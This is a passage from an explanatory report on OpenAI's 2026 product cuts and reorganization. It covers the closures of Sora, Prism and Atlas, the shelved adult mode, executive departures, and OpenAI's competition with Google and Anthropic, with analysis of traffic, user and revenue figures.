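| Atlas | October 2025 | 9 July 2026 | Folded into ChatGPT; the separate browser ended on 9 August |
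| Hardware device | 2025 | No cut announced | Kept |

### Shopping and Sora

OpenAI made its first cut, Instant Checkout, before the meeting. The feature, which OpenAI launched with Etsy and Shopify, let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), a user described what they wanted, picked one of the recommended products, confirmed the shipping details and paid the merchant. The merchant then sent the order and handled any returns.

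Few merchants joined Instant Checkout. On 3 March, Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen merchants on its platform were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopify has millions of merchants. OpenAI removed Instant Checkout the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

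OpenAI explained the change three weeks later, on 24 March, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It wrote that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI worked on helping people find products. Some coverage treats the retreat from shopping as a result of the "side quests" meeting because of the post's date. The order of events makes that unlikely, although The Information reported that Simo had been skeptical of Instant Checkout for some time.

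OpenAI also kept working on shopping, though it dropped its attempt to provide one checkout for everybody. The same post introduced visual browsing, side-by-side product comparisons, and a Walmart app inside ChatGPT with Walmart's own payment system.

OpenAI announced the end of Sora that same Tuesday, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported. (The Next Web's later account wrongly puts it on Monday.) The decision went further than the Journal's reporting had suggested. A week earlier, OpenAI was reportedly planning to move video generation into ChatGPT, but it now said ChatGPT would not make videos either, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the last day of the app and website, and 24 September as the end date for the API, which gave developers more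 time to replace it.

### The adult mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would get an adult mode, which would let it write erotica. OpenAI delayed the feature twice. In mid-March, Tech Brew wrote that it was "very much still on", citing another Wall Street Journal article. The Financial Times reported on 25 March that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

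Focus explains little of OpenAI's decision to halt "Adult Mode". OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and one member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Employees and investors also objected.

OpenAI also needed to keep children out, but its age-verification system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. The Decoder puts the number of underage ChatGPT users at 100 million a week. At the same error rate, the system would mistake about 12 million of them for adults.

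OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), so it could still bring the feature back. The strategy review may have made it easier to stop work on the feature, but the objections were serious enough to explain stopping without it.

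### How OpenAI folded Prism into Codex

OpenAI released Prism, a free website for writing scientific papers, on 27 January 2026 and later folded it into another product. Prism came from OpenAI for Science, a division under Kevin Weil that developed AI tools for researchers.

Many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a system that turns typed commands into formatted pages and equations. OpenAI had bought Crixet, an online LaTeX editor, and built its GPT-5.2 model into it to create Prism. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), the advantage over an ordinary chat window was that the model could work with the whole paper, including its equations and references. A researcher could ask it to revise a passage, find related work or turn a photographed whiteboard into LaTeX, while co-authors edited the same document. Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account could use Prism, with no limit on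 projects or collaborators. OpenAI planned to offer more powerful features through its paid plans over time.

On 4 March OpenAI added Codex to Prism, which let researchers run code, analyze data and draw figures without leaving the page. Codex could also compile a paper, inspect the result and correct it, repeating this as needed (Neowin, 2026).

Six weeks later, on 17 April, news came out that OpenAI was breaking up the science division. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reported that the division's researchers would join other research teams, and that Prism and its staff would move to Codex. Quartz (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson described this as a way to bring the science work directly into the groups responsible for models, products and infrastructure. That was a reasonable argument for Prism, at least, since the product already depended on Codex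 and a separate team would have had to keep adapting to the Codex team's changes.

The website stayed open after the move, and OpenAI did not set a closing date, 1 January 2027, until the autumn. 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026), an article on a Japanese software news site, reports that OpenAI will then delete the data stored in Prism. Scientists who want to keep their projects must export them first, and OpenAI has published a guide to moving to Codex.

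Prism lost its independence in April and will close a little over eleven months after its launch. OpenAI kept the team and at least some of what it had built, but scientists with unfinished papers in Prism may see little difference between absorbing a product and closing it.

### The departures of 17 April

Three executives announced on the day of the science news, a Friday, that they were leaving. The cuts had directly affected two of them:

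- **Kevin Weil** ran OpenAI for Science, which OpenAI was breaking up. He had joined nearly two years earlier and had previously been its chief product officer.
- **Bill Peebles** led Sora, whose closure OpenAI had announced less than a month before. In his farewell note, which LatestLY reproduces in part, he called building it "the honor and adventure of a lifetime".
- **Srinivas Narayanan** was chief technology officer for business applications and led the engineers who worked on the API. He said he wanted to take care of his parents before deciding what to do next.

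The Decoder judged that Weil's and Peebles's departures seemed connected to the restructuring and that Narayanan's looked more personal. This is a sensible reading. Narayanan worked on business products, which OpenAI was trying to expand, and he gave a family reason for leaving. The evidence linking the other two departures to the restructuring is mostly their timing.

The Next Web may have confused Weil with Peebles because it misread a headline. Bloomberg's report that day was titled *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026), which a hurried reader could take to describe one person.

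People also left the parts of the company that OpenAI was building up. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, left in June, about five months after returning to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). The cuts therefore explain at most some of the senior departures in 2026.

### Atlas after the reorganization

OpenAI announced the end of its Atlas browser on 9 July, nearly two months after the reorganization, alongside several announcements about ChatGPT Work. Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) remarked that chatting with a web browser was apparently not that compelling. OpenAI said it was ending Atlas because it was moving the browser's features into ChatGPT and Codex.

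Both may be true. The Journal reported in March that an earlier OpenAI product, an agent that browsed the web for the user, lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for. But the super app was supposed to include browsing from the start, so Atlas's future as a separate browser would have been uncertain even if it had been popular. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* notes that the new ChatGPT desktop app has a browser built in. OpenAI also offered an extension for people who preferred to use ChatGPT in Google Chrome.

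Atlas users, like Prism users, had to move their own data. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told them to export their bookmarks and import them into another browser, and warned that their history would not transfer automatically. It also advised against staying on Atlas, because a discontinued browser might stop receiving security updates.

Brockman took over the product teams on 3 April, after OpenAI had already dropped Instant Checkout, Sora and the adult mode. Prism and Atlas changed hands or closed while he was in charge, but they were part of the super app plan that Simo had been overseeing before her leave. The cuts began before the May reorganization, which gave him a structure for finishing that plan.

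### Did OpenAI become more focused?

On 2 April, about three weeks after warning her staff about distractions, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying TBPN, a popular daily technology talk show hosted by John Coogan and Jordi Hays. The Information reported that some employees thought it was a late April Fools' joke. Simo had led the deal, after a series of public relations stumbles at OpenAI. She told employees that the hosts would keep their editorial independence while advising the company on marketing and communications.

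TBPN looks like a side quest by the standard Simo had just set. A show about the technology industry has little to do with coding tools or business software. OpenAI clearly needed better communications, but it could have hired advisers without buying a media business. The purchase was easier to justify on compute, since a talk show uses very little compared with a video generator.

OpenAI also kept working on consumer products. In May it created a consumer division for health, shopping and personal finance, and by October it had introduced Dots, its platform for personal agents. In October it also connected ChatGPT to Apple's iCloud mail and calendar, according to MacRumors. Analysts who spoke to Tech Brew in March had expected OpenAI to put businesses first, and Mitch Ashley of the research firm Futurum Group predicted that ChatGPT's consumer features would increasingly "serve as a funnel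 to enterprise". These predictions were partly right, given how much OpenAI hoped people would take ChatGPT to work.

OpenAI most clearly reduced the number of separate products it ran. Shopping and browsing continued inside ChatGPT, and Prism's team continued inside Codex. Video generation was the main exception, because OpenAI gave up both the Sora app and the idea of putting video into ChatGPT.

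The hardware project is harder to reconcile with a narrower strategy. OpenAI is developing a consumer device with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. When the press included it among the side quests in March, Altman seemed to confirm on X that he was not abandoning hardware. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to reveal the device in 2026 but, according to court filings, would not ship it before February 2027. OpenAI was still paying to develop a new kind of consumer product that could not bring in sales in 2026.

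## Why did OpenAI close Sora?

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because it wanted the chips for other products. The company gave this reason itself, and the Wall Street Journal's reporting from inside OpenAI largely supports it. Sora was also losing money and users, which made it easier to give up. Better video models from competitors and the arguments over deepfakes and copyright probably mattered less.

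### From preview to closure

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024. Its researchers were interested in video partly as a way to teach AI about the physical world. OpenAI later called this first model "the GPT‑1 moment for video", after the early language model that began its GPT series. The model had picked up a simple form of object permanence, the understanding that objects still exist when they are out of sight. This ability emerged as OpenAI put more compute into training, without being programmed in.

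OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024 and launched Sora 2 and its social app on 30 September 2025. It said Sora 2 might be a "GPT-3.5 moment", a reference to the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI hoped for another mass-market hit, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. For a few weeks it seemed to have one. Axios reported that the app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

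The closure surprised people because OpenAI had kept working on Sora until the day before. The trade publication TechInformed lists several of the last changes:

- On 12 March 2026, OpenAI let developers make longer and sharper videos through the API.
- On 13 March, it withdrew the original Sora in the United States. A notice on its forum, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, told users that Sora 2 would be the only video tool "going forward".
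- On 19 March, it added a video editor.

OpenAI published a post about Sora's safety protections on 23 March and announced the closure on 24 March. It probably either decided very quickly or told very few people, because a company doesn't usually build an editor for a product it is about to close.

In the caption of its farewell video, the Sora team wrote that it had decided to stop "after careful internal discussion about our broader research priorities", according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

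The app and website stopped working on 26 April. The API's end date was 24 September, exactly six months after OpenAI notified developers. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, commits the company to at least six months' notice for models in general use, so the API date may just follow from that rule. OpenAI recommends a replacement for almost every other model on the list, but none for Sora.

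Before the app closed, users could download individual videos and images from their libraries, according to a version of OpenAI's help page quoted by the game development site 80 Level. After the closure, they could still request an export from a special page and wait for an email. OpenAI advised them to do so soon because it planned to delete everything permanently, but it didn't give a date. Users could spend unused Sora credits on Codex.

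### How many people used Sora?

Sora's popularity peaked in its second month. The market research firm Sensor Tower gave its download estimates to Hayden Field of The Verge, and Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, published them:

| Month | Downloads worldwide |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 4.8 million |
| November 2025 | 6.1 million |
| December 2025 | 3.2 million |
| January 2026 | 2.1 million |
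| February 2026 | 1.4 million |
| March 2026 (part of the month) | 1.1 million |

Seema Shah, a vice president at Sensor Tower, told Field she found it most notable that downloads fell while OpenAI was opening the app to new countries. The new markets should have produced some growth even if Americans had lost interest. The March figure is incomplete, so the decline may have been slowing by then, but Sora was still far below its peak.

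Appfigures, a competing firm, estimated a 32% drop in December, smaller than the 48% that Sensor Tower's figures imply. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) adds that Appfigures also saw users spending less each month.

Downloads don't measure how many people kept using the app. The Journal reported that use peaked at about a million people and fell below 500,000. Many retellings just call them "users", but the gaming site Kotaku specifies daily users, which is more plausible because people had downloaded the app nearly 11 million times by the end of November. Either way, the audience was tiny compared with the more than 900 million people who used OpenAI's main product each week.

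PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) cites the Journal's report that some employees were surprised by how many resources OpenAI gave Sora when demand for it seemed so low.

### What did Sora cost?

Articles about the closure give very different figures for Sora's cost. Forbes estimated $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year, while TechCrunch reported about $1 million a day, or $365 million a year.

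The Forbes figure is an outside estimate from the autumn of 2025, when the app was new. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI roughly $1.30 to make. Forbes then had to estimate how many clips people were making. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* cautioned at the time that the calculation depended on things that kept changing, including chip prices, the model's efficiency and the number of users.

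At $1.30 each, $15 million a day would pay for about 11.5 million clips. If a million people used Sora on its best days, as the Journal later reported, they would have had to average 11 or 12 clips each. Some enthusiasts surely made that many, but many people on a video app mostly watch. Developers and website visitors also made clips, though probably not enough to make up the difference.

Later articles often repeated the estimate without these doubts. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) credited the figure to Forbes but reported it in the present tense, although Sora had lost about half its users by then. PetaPixel's commentary *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026) used the estimate to argue that Google was probably spending a similar amount on its own video generator.

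TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI really shut down Sora* (2026) takes its figure from the Wall Street Journal. Kotaku quotes the Journal's original sentence, which puts the loss at "roughly a million dollars a day" and credits the figure to one person with knowledge of the matter. All the articles that give this number therefore seem to depend on one unnamed person. TechCrunch also changed the meaning slightly by writing that the app was "burning through" the money. The Journal's figure is a loss, which is cost minus revenue, so the total cost would have been somewhat higher than that.

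Revenue can't explain the difference between the two figures, however. If Sora cost $15 million a day and lost only $1 million, it must have earned $14 million a day, more than a fifth of OpenAI's March revenue of about $66 million a day. Even if Sora's costs had halved along with its use, it would have needed to earn a tenth of the company's revenue, and users' spending in the app was falling. OpenAI may have made the model much cheaper to run over the winter, but it seems more likely that Forbes's estimate was too high from the start.

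The $1 million figure is better because it apparently came from someone with inside knowledge. It is still only a rough guide to the size of the loss, since it is unclear whether the person included the cost of training new models or which months they had in mind. The $15 million figure is not a reliable guide to what Sora cost when it closed.

The evidence is stronger for the simpler claim that Sora lost money. On 30 October 2025 Bill Peebles, who ran Sora, wrote publicly that its economics were "currently completely unsustainable". He didn't say how much it was losing, but as head of the product he had little reason to exaggerate.

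A loss of $365 million a year would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue at its March rate. The company could have afforded that for a product it believed in, so the financial loss doesn't fully explain why it closed Sora so abruptly.

### Why OpenAI wanted the chips back

In its standard statement to reporters, OpenAI cited growing demand for computing power as a reason for closing Sora. The company told Information Age that it needed to put "the highest-value uses" first. It said it would concentrate on agents and its goal of artificial general intelligence.

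The Journal's investigation a few days later reached a similar conclusion. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, summarizes it as showing that OpenAI closed Sora because it was desperate to free up computing resources for its coding and business products, not because of the bills or the copyright problems. The Decoder's summary gives more weight to Sora's other troubles but also presents the need to move compute as decisive.

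The closure makes sense even if Sora lost only $1 million a day, because OpenAI was short of chips throughout the company. The money probably mattered less than the other work Sora's chips could have been doing.

OpenAI closed Sora both to pursue something more valuable and because people had lost interest, though the first reason sounds better coming from a company. If the app had still been growing as it was in November, choosing between it and Codex would have been much harder. The Journal also connected the closure to OpenAI's preparations for a possible IPO, when investors would look closely at products that lost money.

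### Stronger video models

None of OpenAI's public statements about the closure blamed better models from other companies. People who work with AI video did.

One of them was Trevor Harries-Jones, a board member of the Render Network Foundation, a nonprofit that lets creators compare AI video tools. He told Field that Sora had started very strongly, but that competitors had since overtaken it and it was no longer the best choice for any use. This is a serious problem for a video model because users can switch easily. Somebody who wants a ten-second clip can give the same description to Google's model or Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, and use whichever result looks best.

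Sacra's investment research report *Why Sora failed* (2026) attributes Sora's failure to keep up to its rivals' ownership of video platforms. The leading models belonged to Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou, which own YouTube, TikTok and Kwai. These platforms give them an enormous supply of new videos for training and data on what people watch, while OpenAI had to make deals with other companies for material. Most people also watched AI videos, including those made with Sora, on these platforms or Instagram. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from outside OpenAI and doesn't show what the company's executives discussed.

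Competition may have influenced the decision indirectly. To catch up, OpenAI would have needed to train a new video model, which takes a lot of compute. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI canceled those training runs.

### Deepfakes and copyright

Sora drew criticism almost immediately for letting people put copyrighted characters into their videos unless the owner had asked OpenAI to exclude them. Users made clips of characters from *Dragon Ball Z* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*, among many others. Altman had let people use his face, so some clips showed him grilling Pikachu or stealing drawings from the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI responded within days by requiring the owners' permission first.

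The arguments over real people were more serious. Sora's users made deepfakes, or convincing fake videos, of dead celebrities, including Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted such videos only after protests from families' estates and an actors' union. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* also describes realistic videos of people committing crimes that never happened, such as shoplifting.

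OpenAI had some warning of this. Its *Sora 2 System Card*, a safety document published on launch day, acknowledged that the model's more advanced abilities could bring new risks.

These disputes are unlikely to be the main reason for the closure, because the timing doesn't fit. OpenAI faced much of the criticism in the autumn of 2025, when it changed the rules and kept the app open. In December, Disney, one of the world's largest owners of famous characters, agreed to work with OpenAI.

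They may still have made Sora harder to defend inside the company. The Journal found that employees were increasingly worried that low-quality, attention-seeking videos would damage OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI was trying to sell Codex to large companies at the time, and Sora clips that showed its chief executive stealing from Studio Ghibli are unlikely to have helped.

### The Disney agreement

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* to OpenAI for three years. Sora's users would have been able to put Mickey Mouse or Cinderella in their videos legally, and Disney would have shown a selection of the videos on Disney+.

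Disney also planned to buy $1 billion of OpenAI shares, with an option to buy more, and to become a major customer. It intended to build new products with OpenAI's models and to give its employees ChatGPT. This part of the agreement was arguably closer to OpenAI's new strategy than Sora was.

Companies normally pay Disney a fee to use Mickey Mouse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) described this deal as "entirely in stock warrants rather than a cash licensing fee". A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price agreed in advance, and it becomes valuable if the shares rise above that price. OpenAI would apparently have given Disney a chance to profit from OpenAI's growth in exchange for the use of its characters. The option to buy more shares that Field mentions is probably the same arrangement.

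This helps explain why, as a person familiar with the deal told Axios, no money changed hands. OpenAI owed no cash for the characters, and Disney had evidently not yet paid for its shares when OpenAI closed Sora, a little over three months into the agreement. The $1 billion in headlines about OpenAI "losing" money was an investment it had expected but never received. The amount was also small compared with the company's other fundraising. On the day it announced the closure, OpenAI added $10 billion to a funding round that already exceeded $110 billion.

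Disney seems to have had almost no warning. According to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, teams from the two companies reportedly met on the Monday to discuss a joint project, and Disney learned of the closure half an hour later. Publicly, Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision to "exit the video generation business" and would continue to work with other AI platforms.

Dave Davis of Protege, a company that licenses video and audio for training AI, took this as a sign that Disney remained open to similar deals. But in February 2026, Disney and other studios had begun legal action against ByteDance after people used its Seedance model to make videos of well-known characters and actors.

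### Did closing the app help the people it had harmed?

Sam Gregory runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI. He told Field that he wasn't sorry to see Sora go but was angry about how it happened. In his view, AI companies change course for business reasons, not because their products hurt people. He also argued that in six months Sora had made it normal for people to doubt whatever appeared in their feeds, from casual comedy to footage of the conflict in Iran. He said "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone".

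The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished parts of Field's article as *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, and added to the headline that civil society was criticizing a "lack of redress". "Redress" is the Centre's word. Gregory's quoted remarks are about harm to public trust and don't mention compensation or help for particular victims. But the Centre's criticism is fair, because a family that objected to a fake video of a dead relative got nothing from the closure except an end to new ones from Sora. Deleting users' accounts does not remove copies already posted on TikTok or YouTube.

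The article's only response from OpenAI is a general statement about ending Sora, which does not mention harm. OpenAI's safety post of 23 March described stricter protections for videos of children and teenagers, but those measures were meant to prevent future abuse and did nothing for people who already appeared in videos without their consent.

### What survived

OpenAI kept Sora's research team but gave it a different goal. The company said the team would continue its work on "world simulation" to help build robots that can do physical tasks. A world simulation model predicts how a scene will change, such as what happens to a cup if a robot's hand pushes it toward the edge of a table. A robot could use such predictions to test a movement before making it. A video generator needs some of the same knowledge to make a falling cup look realistic.

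OpenAI seems to have wanted to make this distinction clear on the day. Its announcement on X first read "We're saying goodbye to Sora", but OpenAI soon changed "Sora" to "the Sora app". Field suggested that OpenAI made the change to leave room for further research with the underlying model. The video research is probably less ambitious now, given the canceled training runs, and the team lost its leader when Peebles left in April. OpenAI also kept image generation, and the old Sora announcement now directs visitors to ChatGPT's image tool.

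Sora may return under another company. Peebles founded a new startup with Jeffrey Katzenberg, a longtime Hollywood executive, and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of Dropbox. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* cited people familiar with the matter as saying the startup would train its own video models for filmmakers. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the startup access to Sora.

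The startup would adapt the model and sell the film industry software or services based on it. According to *OpenAI May Bring Back Sora Through Hollywood Startup for Professional Filmmakers* (Negi, 2026), the two sides had not settled whether the startup would receive Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, the startup could change Sora much more deeply, but AI companies guard them closely because anyone who has them can run the model independently. Peebles already knows how OpenAI built and trained Sora, which may make sharing the weights less risky.

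OpenAI would receive shares in the startup in return, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese account of the report that wrongly dates Sora's closure to May, the month of the reorganization. Neither company had commented publicly on the talks. A deal could let OpenAI profit from AI video without running its own video app, though it isn't clear whose chips would generate the videos.

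## Was it a response to Anthropic and Google, and did OpenAI catch up?

Competition drove much of the change at OpenAI. Google caused the first alarm in December 2025, but Anthropic probably mattered more by the time of the reorganization. In late 2026, OpenAI still had a larger audience than Google's chatbot. Anthropic's revenue was still far higher than OpenAI's, but the relative gap had stopped widening. The reorganization probably contributed only a little to these results, because OpenAI also released new models and cut its prices in the same months.

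### The "code red" over Google

Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and its chatbot. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 and immediately put it into its search engine and other products. Two weeks later, on 1 December, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and saying the company would put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other work. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to a report by The Information summarized in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also cites people who knew about the memo. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT came out.

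The alarm was supposed to last eight weeks and end in late January with a major product update, according to Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*. OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model in mid-December and a new image generator on 16 December. Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months, but that the extra resources had helped.

OpenAI had good reasons to worry about Google in particular. Google could afford to give Gemini away, and it already had nine products with more than a billion users each. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that a better model from Google could kill OpenAI's API business, and that a free one could kill ChatGPT subscriptions. There were also rumors that several of OpenAI's large training runs in 2025 had produced no improvement. But OpenAI had declared code reds before, over the Chinese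 company DeepSeek and over Anthropic, so this one was less desperate than the name suggests. One employee described the mood as focused and said the company had been "starting to get distracted".

The Next Web presented the May reorganization as the end of a retreat that began with this memo. That fairly describes how OpenAI narrowed its work, but the two decisions had different aims. In December Altman wanted a better chatbot and delayed work on agents, advertising and shopping. In May Brockman reorganized the product teams around agents. Google's progress doesn't explain that change of direction very well.

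### The "wake-up call" from Anthropic

Anthropic's progress explains it better. At the March meeting where Simo warned about "side quests", she said Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers*. She said OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", but she didn't formally declare one. Tangermann's *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* quotes her doubting that it made sense to declare "codes for everything".

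Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, had become popular with programmers and companies. According to Tangermann, the two products had set off a trillion-dollar fall in share prices the month before, as investors worried that agents would make conventional business software obsolete.

Business customers matter to AI companies because they can use far more of a model than an individual subscriber does. A company whose agents work through its internal data may pay for an enormous number of tokens every day. OpenAI knew this well before March. Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, said at a Fortune event in December, "I wake up every day and think about enterprise." Simo's remarks made an existing goal more urgent.

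In late 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI objected that Menlo was an investor in Anthropic, and pointed out that more than a million business customers used OpenAI's tools. Menlo's investment is a good reason to be careful with its estimate, but OpenAI's customer count doesn't refute it, because a million customers who each spend a little can bring in less revenue than a few thousand who spend a lot.

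Revenue figures published that spring supported the general picture. Anthropic's run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month equaled a run rate of about $24 billion. More than 1,000 of Anthropic's business customers were spending over $1 million a year each.

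*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents became good enough to cause a surge in sales around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. It compares this to the launch of ChatGPT, which turned a niche technology into a large business. If this is right, OpenAI, which had started the industry's first big boom, missed the start of the second.

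Brockman's May memo set the goal of winning "across both consumer and enterprise", as The Decoder quoted it, but the published passages don't name a competitor. The appointments suggest a response to Anthropic more than to Google. Putting the leader of Codex in charge of ChatGPT made sense for a company trying to catch Anthropic, while Gemini's growth would have been a stranger reason to move the head of ChatGPT to another job.

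In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a person familiar with the matter who said Brockman hoped a new leadership team would take OpenAI past Anthropic in enterprise adoption. The source was unnamed and the report came three months after the reorganization, but the account fits what Simo had said in March.

OpenAI competed with Cursor as well as Anthropic in coding. The Next Web reported in May that Cursor had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue, so OpenAI would have had a reason to invest in Codex even if Anthropic had been doing less well.

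### How much ground had ChatGPT lost to Google?

Articles about the reorganization often illustrated Google's progress with figures from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. The Next Web wrote in May that ChatGPT's share of AI web traffic had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% "over the past twelve months", while Gemini's had risen from 5.7% to 21.5%.

These figures were more than four months old by then. Verma (2026), in *SimilarWeb Report Shows ChatGPT’s Share Falling While Gemini Grows Fast*, dates the 64.5% to 2 January 2026 and the 86.7% to about a year before that. Gemini's 21.5% comes from the same January report, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*. Similarweb's next figures, which PPC Land (2026) reported in June, show that ChatGPT's share had fallen a good deal further by the time of the reorganization:

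| Date | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2025 | 86.7% | 5.7% |
| About June 2025 | 76.4% | 8.9% |
| 2 January 2026 | 64.5% | 21.5% |
| 26 May 2026 | 52.7% | 27.3% |

The last row dates from 11 days after the reorganization, too soon for Brockman's changes to have had much effect.

Claude's share rose from 1.6% to 8.9% in the year to May. PPC Land attributes 2.9 points of that increase to a single month, but its own timeline shows Claude's share at 6.0% in March, so the 2.9-point gain took longer than a month.

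ChatGPT lost share without losing many visits. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly flat between June 2025 and May 2026 while the whole category grew. Suppose that for every 100 visits to AI websites in June 2025, 76 went to ChatGPT, nine to Gemini and two to Claude. If ChatGPT still received 76 visits the following May, and these were now 53% of the total, the total would have grown to about 143, with about 39 going to Gemini and about 13 to Claude.

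Gemini's traffic roughly quadrupled while ChatGPT's stayed flat. This was a problem for OpenAI, which needed growth to pay for its data centers. Flat traffic does not indicate a mass departure of users, though, and many people probably used both.

Web traffic is also a narrow measure of a chatbot's success, for several reasons:

- **It leaves out phone apps.** Similarweb found that use of ChatGPT's own app in the United States was still growing solidly, while Gemini's app grew more slowly than those of ChatGPT's other challengers.
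- **It probably leaves out AI answers in Google's search results.** PPC Land reports that people asked Similarweb about this, and that its description of the data implies it counts only direct visits to AI sites. Google's AI would then reach many more people than Gemini's share suggests.
- **It misses most use by developers.** A company that builds OpenAI's models into its own software doesn't send visitors to ChatGPT's website, and neither does a programmer who runs Codex in a terminal.
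- **It says nothing about money.** Somebody who asks a free chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an employee whose company pays for every token.

The last two points make web traffic especially unhelpful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, Claude had less than a tenth of the visits, but Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI.

### Weekly users and monthly users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In October Alphabet, Google's parent company, said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods.

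A person who opens an app once in October is one of its monthly users for October, but is a weekly user in only one week of that month. An app's monthly total is therefore higher than its weekly total, unless exactly the same people come back every week. ChatGPT must have had more than 1.2 billion monthly users, and Gemini fewer than 1 billion weekly ones, so OpenAI's lead was larger than the two figures suggest. (OpenAI's September figure covered all its products, but ChatGPT must account for nearly all of it.)

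Comparing each company with its own past is safer. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, so its audience grew by a little over half in a year. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that autumn, and its audience grew by roughly half. By this measure, Google was barely catching up. The web traffic figures are much worse for OpenAI, perhaps partly because people use ChatGPT's app instead of its website.

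ChatGPT's growth also seems to have picked up in 2026. It added about 100 million weekly users between October and March, and about 300 million in the following six months. OpenAI gave most of these figures as "more than" a round number, so the change may have been less sharp than it looks. The reorganization happened in the middle of the faster period, but several new models also came out during that time.

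### Did OpenAI catch up with Anthropic in revenue?

OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 and well behind in the second. In the third quarter, it grew slightly faster than Anthropic but barely narrowed the gap.

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's revenue per $1 of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | About $1.20 |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.58 |
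| July to September | $10 billion | $17 billion | $0.59 |

OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters come from Zhitong Finance's *The AI competition has entered the “ROI decisive period”*. Anthropic's first-quarter figure comes from investor documents that Fortune (2026) described in August, and its later results come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

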